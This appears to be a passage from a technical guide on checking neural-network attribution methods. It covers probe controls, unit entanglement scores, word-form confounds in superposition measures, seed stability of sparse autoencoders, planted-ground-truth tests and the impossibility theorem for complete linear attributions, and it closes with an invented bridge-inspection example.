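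For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples, trains a control probe on the result, and averages over ten shuffles. It then reports

$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{control error}}$$

If a probe's estimates of the latitude of cities are off by 5 degrees on average and the control probe's are off by 20, the probe error reduction (PER) is 0.75. A PER of zero means the probe does no better than the control.

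A good control preserves any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position alone can't explain their success.

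Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a control task. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which a language model's layers usually preserve, so a probe can do well on the control task because the representation is rich. Barez and colleagues rightly conclude from low selectivity that we can't tell what the probe used.

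### The property behind each kind of attribution

Each kind of attribution relies on something more specific than the presence of information in the representation. For an attention map, or a map computed from a late layer, the user can probe for position and pixel content to test whether each position still describes its own patch. The user should test the most strongly highlighted tokens separately, since these may be outliers. Attributions to dictionary features depend on how well the dictionary reconstructs the activation, so the user should measure how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on the same kind of input as the attribution. For attributions to training examples, the user should check whether the scores predict the results of retraining on subsets of the data.

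Credit to single units requires that the units separate the properties of interest. An entropy score can measure how far they fail to do so. Let $R_{ij}$ be the average size of the change in unit $i$ when property $j$ changes and everything else stays the same. With $K$ properties, the entanglement of unit $i$ is

$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

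where terms with $p_{ij} = 0$ count as zero. The score is 0 for a unit that responds to one property and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. Here is an invented layer with three units and two properties.

| Unit | Change with fur | Change with lighting | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For unit 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Dividing by $\log 2$, or 0.69, gives 0.81. Weighting each unit by its total response gives a score for the whole layer of (4 × 0.81 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.66. Given these scores, a user shouldn't read credit to unit 1 or unit 3 as credit to fur.

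A layer can still distinguish two properties when its units have high scores. Two units that hold the sum and the difference of fur and lighting both score 1, but the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both score 0, so it is worth recomputing the score along a dictionary's directions before rejecting the layer. The score also doesn't detect fracture, since two units that each respond to half of a face would both score 0. It also requires inputs that differ in only one property, which may not exist if furry animals always appear in bright light.

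The disentanglement score of Bertolini and colleagues is the variance among the attribution maps of different dimensions, and computing it doesn't require labelled properties. A high score is supposed to mean that the maps don't overlap. If each map is scaled from 0 to 1, the highest possible score is one quarter, which occurs when every position has the value 1 in half of the maps and 0 in the other half.

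This makes the score unreliable as a measure of overlap when there are more than two dimensions. Suppose four dimensions each highlight a different quarter of the image. Each position is highlighted in one of the four maps, so the variance is ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19. If instead two dimensions highlight the left half and the other two highlight the right half, the variance is 0.25, so the representation with duplicate maps gets the better score.

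### Shared words that look like superposition

Measures of superposition can count a repeated word as several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers, a standard measure may count two concepts when the neuron may be responding only to the word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two explanations with four kinds of sentence pair. The target words in a pair had the same form or different forms, and the same meaning or different meanings. For each kind of pair, the researchers measured the average similarity $S$ of the neuron activations at the target words. They then computed

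$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{form only}} - S_{\text{meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

where the subscripts say what the two words share. A positive value means that sharing a form makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does.

The value was positive in all nine language models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, $R_{\text{lex}}$ was 0.45, and the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only a form and 0.076 for pairs that shared only a meaning. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so deeper layers distinguish meanings better.

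Some of this similarity may reflect missing information. GPT-2 processes a word without access to the text after it, so in a sentence that begins "The bank", nothing yet indicates which meaning applies. But the order was the same in BERT, which uses the words on both sides.

A standard score flagged some neurons as responding to several concepts, but about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated those neurons shared a word form. This figure comes from a dataset of words with several meanings, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary text. When the researchers corrected the score for neurons that detect word forms, 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in a middle layer of GPT-2 were no longer flagged, and the average across layers was 10.4 percent. They call this a conservative lower bound.

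SAEs had the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large gave similar results. Some of these features may represent neither form nor meaning, although Ait Hou and Hwa describe them as representing a word form. Their main example responds about equally to both meanings of 232 words and is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, which is far too often to identify a particular word.

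A practical check is to see whether the examples that activate a feature most strongly share a word, such as "bank", and, if so, to test whether the feature distinguishes that word's meanings. An attribution to a feature that doesn't distinguish them may still be faithful, but it can't show that the model used the financial meaning of "bank".

### Stable features and shared starting points

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured seed dependence feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. All the SAEs saw the same data in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. For each feature direction $v_i$ in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction:

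$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(v_i, v_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

The unstable features mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable features, and groups of unstable features four times as large because those are active less often. Removing the unstable features still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less. The automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation more often. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88 percent accuracy.

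As the researchers increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

Individually unstable features still occupied much the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by building artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions confined to a single plane. The 80 unrestricted directions reappeared in almost every SAE, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each training run may find a different set. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

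For attribution, this suggests adding up the credit over a group of unstable features. With the credit formula for dictionary features, the sum is

$$\sum_j f_j\,(v_j \cdot \nabla_h y) = \Big(\sum_j f_j v_j\Big) \cdot \nabla_h y$$

The right side depends only on the vector that the group reconstructs. So if two SAEs divide a plane into different features but reconstruct the same vector in it, they give the plane the same total credit, even if they have no features in common.

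Seed stability can also distinguish a trained model from a random one, which automatic interpretation scores can fail to do. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. But stability is a poor criterion for choosing between dictionaries. Only 0.3 percent of a ReLU SAE's features were unstable, but it explained 83.3 percent of the variance, compared with 89.2 percent for a TopK SAE at similar sparsity.

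Agreement between seeds is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examined archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues had proposed as a more stable design. An archetypal SAE keeps each dictionary direction close to a weighted average of fixed points in the data, usually cluster centres. In the original comparison, every run used the same cluster centres as its starting dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

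Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same starting dictionary. The table shows the share of variance explained ($R^2$) and the average cosine distance between two trained dictionaries after matching their directions as well as possible. A lower distance means more agreement. The image activations came from DINOv2 and the text activations from Pythia-160M.

| SAE | Distance, images | Distance, text | $R^2$, images | $R^2$, text |
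|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

A shared starting dictionary alone produced more agreement than the archetypal design did. When archetypal SAEs started from different random dictionaries, the average distance from each direction to its nearest match fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs, that distance fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

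Cosine similarity was also misleading because the activations had a large mean, and vectors that share a large offset point in similar directions even if they otherwise differ. The cluster centres for text had an average cosine of 0.362 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after the researchers subtracted the mean activation. They made this correction before computing the values in the table.

The experiments cover one class of images (rabbits), one layer of a small language model and one group of settings, so the archetypal design might still help elsewhere. Either way, users should give each run a different starting point and record the distance between runs from the beginning of training, since only a falling distance shows that the data made the runs converge.

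### AttributionLab and planted ground truth

Random controls can show that a score arises without learning, but they can't show whether an attribution method finds the inputs that a working model uses. One way to test this is to create data in which only certain parts of each image determine the label, train a network on that data, and check whether the method highlights those parts.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network may not use the features that designers planted in its training data. The researchers trained a network on two images, one for each class. Each image had one object in the centre and another near the edge, and either object was enough to identify the class. The network classified both images correctly. When the researchers showed it the objects separately, it was 100 percent accurate with only the edge objects but 50 percent accurate with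 only the central ones. An attribution map that ignored the central object would have failed a test based on the planted features, even though it was probably faithful to this network.

The example is extreme because two training images hardly constrain a network. The central object could also have had some effect on the scores without changing the predicted class. But the example still shows that you can't tell from perfect accuracy which of several sufficient clues a model uses.

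Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common of several colours in an image by counting pixels. To recognise a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values with small circuits of ReLU units. The first circuit below outputs 1 for every whole number above $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs 1 only for the number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

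Every pixel of a target colour adds the same amount to that colour's logit, so the researchers know the correct attribution. They count a method as failing if its $F_1$ score is below 0.5. This score combines the share of credit the method gives to relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it finds.

Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, a method that compares activations with those for reference inputs, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong. A poor representation did not cause these failures, because the researchers built the network to do its task correctly. However, integrated gradients with a black baseline may partly measure something different. If the network responds differently to black than to the background colour, background pixels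 do contribute to the difference between its output for the image and its output for a black one.

A method that fails this test has failed on at least one working network, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on a trained network. The test uses only convolutional and fully connected networks that perform simple tasks, so it doesn't cover transformers.

### Interventions on inputs that played no part in the ranking

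The final check is to change the highest-ranked parts of the representation and measure how the output changes. The user should do this on new inputs, because any ranking partly reflects random error. If 1,000 features had no effect but the estimates contained random errors, the top ten would still look important on the inputs used to rank them. The user should also predict the direction of the change in advance and compare the result with the effect of changing random parts of the same size.

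The choice of replacement pixels also matters, because a network may react to any pixels unlike those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked attribution methods with three common perturbation tests and compared the rankings with the known truth. With the added channels, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion, which adds pixels in order of their attribution. It fell from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which removes random groups of pixels. Covering an object with matching background is therefore a better test than setting its pixels to black.

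### The impossibility theorem

Users can't be sure that integrated gradients will answer their question, even if the representation passes every check. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of an input part over many combinations of the others. As before, a method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, but here the baseline can be an average over many inputs. Linearity, in their sense, applies when the model is a sum of functions that each use one input. Each input must then get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

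The theorem treats the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near an input $x$, such as whether the output rises or falls as $x_j$ increases. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every rule that the user might follow,

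$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

This result also requires that the input can vary continuously around $x$ and that the baseline includes nearby values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must include ones that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

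A model with one input shows why completeness is not enough. Let the input be $x = 2$ and the baseline 0, and compare

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so integrated gradients gives $x$ an attribution of 2 in both. But near $x = 2$, $A$ has a slope of 1 and $B$ has a slope of −1. Someone who took the positive attribution to mean that increasing $x$ would increase the output would be wrong about $B$.

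Suppose a backbone stores $x$ in one unit and has two heads, $A$ and $B$, on top of it. A probe recovers $x$ perfectly, the unit has no entanglement, and every training run could produce the same unit. Even with this ideal representation, the attribution does not distinguish $A$ from $B$.

The credit is faithful in both cases, since it correctly measures the change in output between 0 and 2. Likewise, the zero gradient in Sundararajan and colleagues' example was correct for small changes, though misleading about the total change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always determine local sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough.

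The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere. It is also a worst-case result and doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then asked the recourse and spurious-feature questions about individual inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image questions were about single pixels, though, and a user who asks about a whole object might get a more reliable answer.

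The researchers recommend answering such questions by running the model on many altered inputs, which can take a lot of computation. For ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases in which a 5 percent change to the pixels moves the output by more than 1 percent. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, but a question about one region as a whole may need only a few runs per image.

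### An invented case

In this invented example, engineers train a linear head on a frozen vision transformer to sort photographs of steel bridges into "repair" and "no repair". Inspectors sometimes draw a chalk circle around damaged steel, and integrated gradients often highlights the circle. The engineers want to know whether wiping off the chalk would lower the predicted probability of "repair". They compute attributions for the difference between the two logits.

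They train one probe to detect chalk and another to detect rust. The photographs show only 60 bridges, so a probe might recognise the bridge instead of the chalk or rust. To check for this, the control task gives each bridge a random label. On new photographs of the same bridges, the probes are 94 percent accurate for chalk and 88 percent for rust, compared with 61 percent for the control labels. The layer therefore contains information about both chalk and rust.

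Next, the engineers check the model's attention map, which has bright spots in the sky. A probe correctly predicts the position of the tokens at those spots only 12 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for other tokens. The engineers therefore stop using the attention map but keep integrated gradients, which doesn't have this weakness.

They repeat the training with different sets of bridges rather than different seeds. A linear head trained with cross-entropy and weight decay has a single best solution, so changing only the seed would produce the same head in every completed run. The chalk covers 4 percent of the average marked photograph but gets between 24 and 30 percent of the attribution with each set.

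The engineers then train the same kind of head on an untrained backbone, and the chalk gets 26 percent of the attribution. Chalk is bright, and integrated gradients with a black baseline tends to give bright pixels more attribution. The engineers can no longer treat the highlighted circle as evidence that the classifier learned to use chalk, but they haven't shown that the map is wrong.

To test whether the classifier relies on chalk, the engineers take 300 marked photographs of bridges not used in training and cover the chalk with steel texture from the same picture. The log-odds of "repair" fall by 1.6 on average, enough to lower a probability of 80 percent to 45 percent. Covering an equal area of unmarked steel lowers them by only 0.1, and drawing circles on sound steel raises them by 1.2. The classifier does rely on chalk, as the map indicated, although the random control had shown that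 the map was weak evidence. Because the probe could detect rust from the same layer, the engineers try a new head, trained on photographs without chalk, before considering a new backbone.
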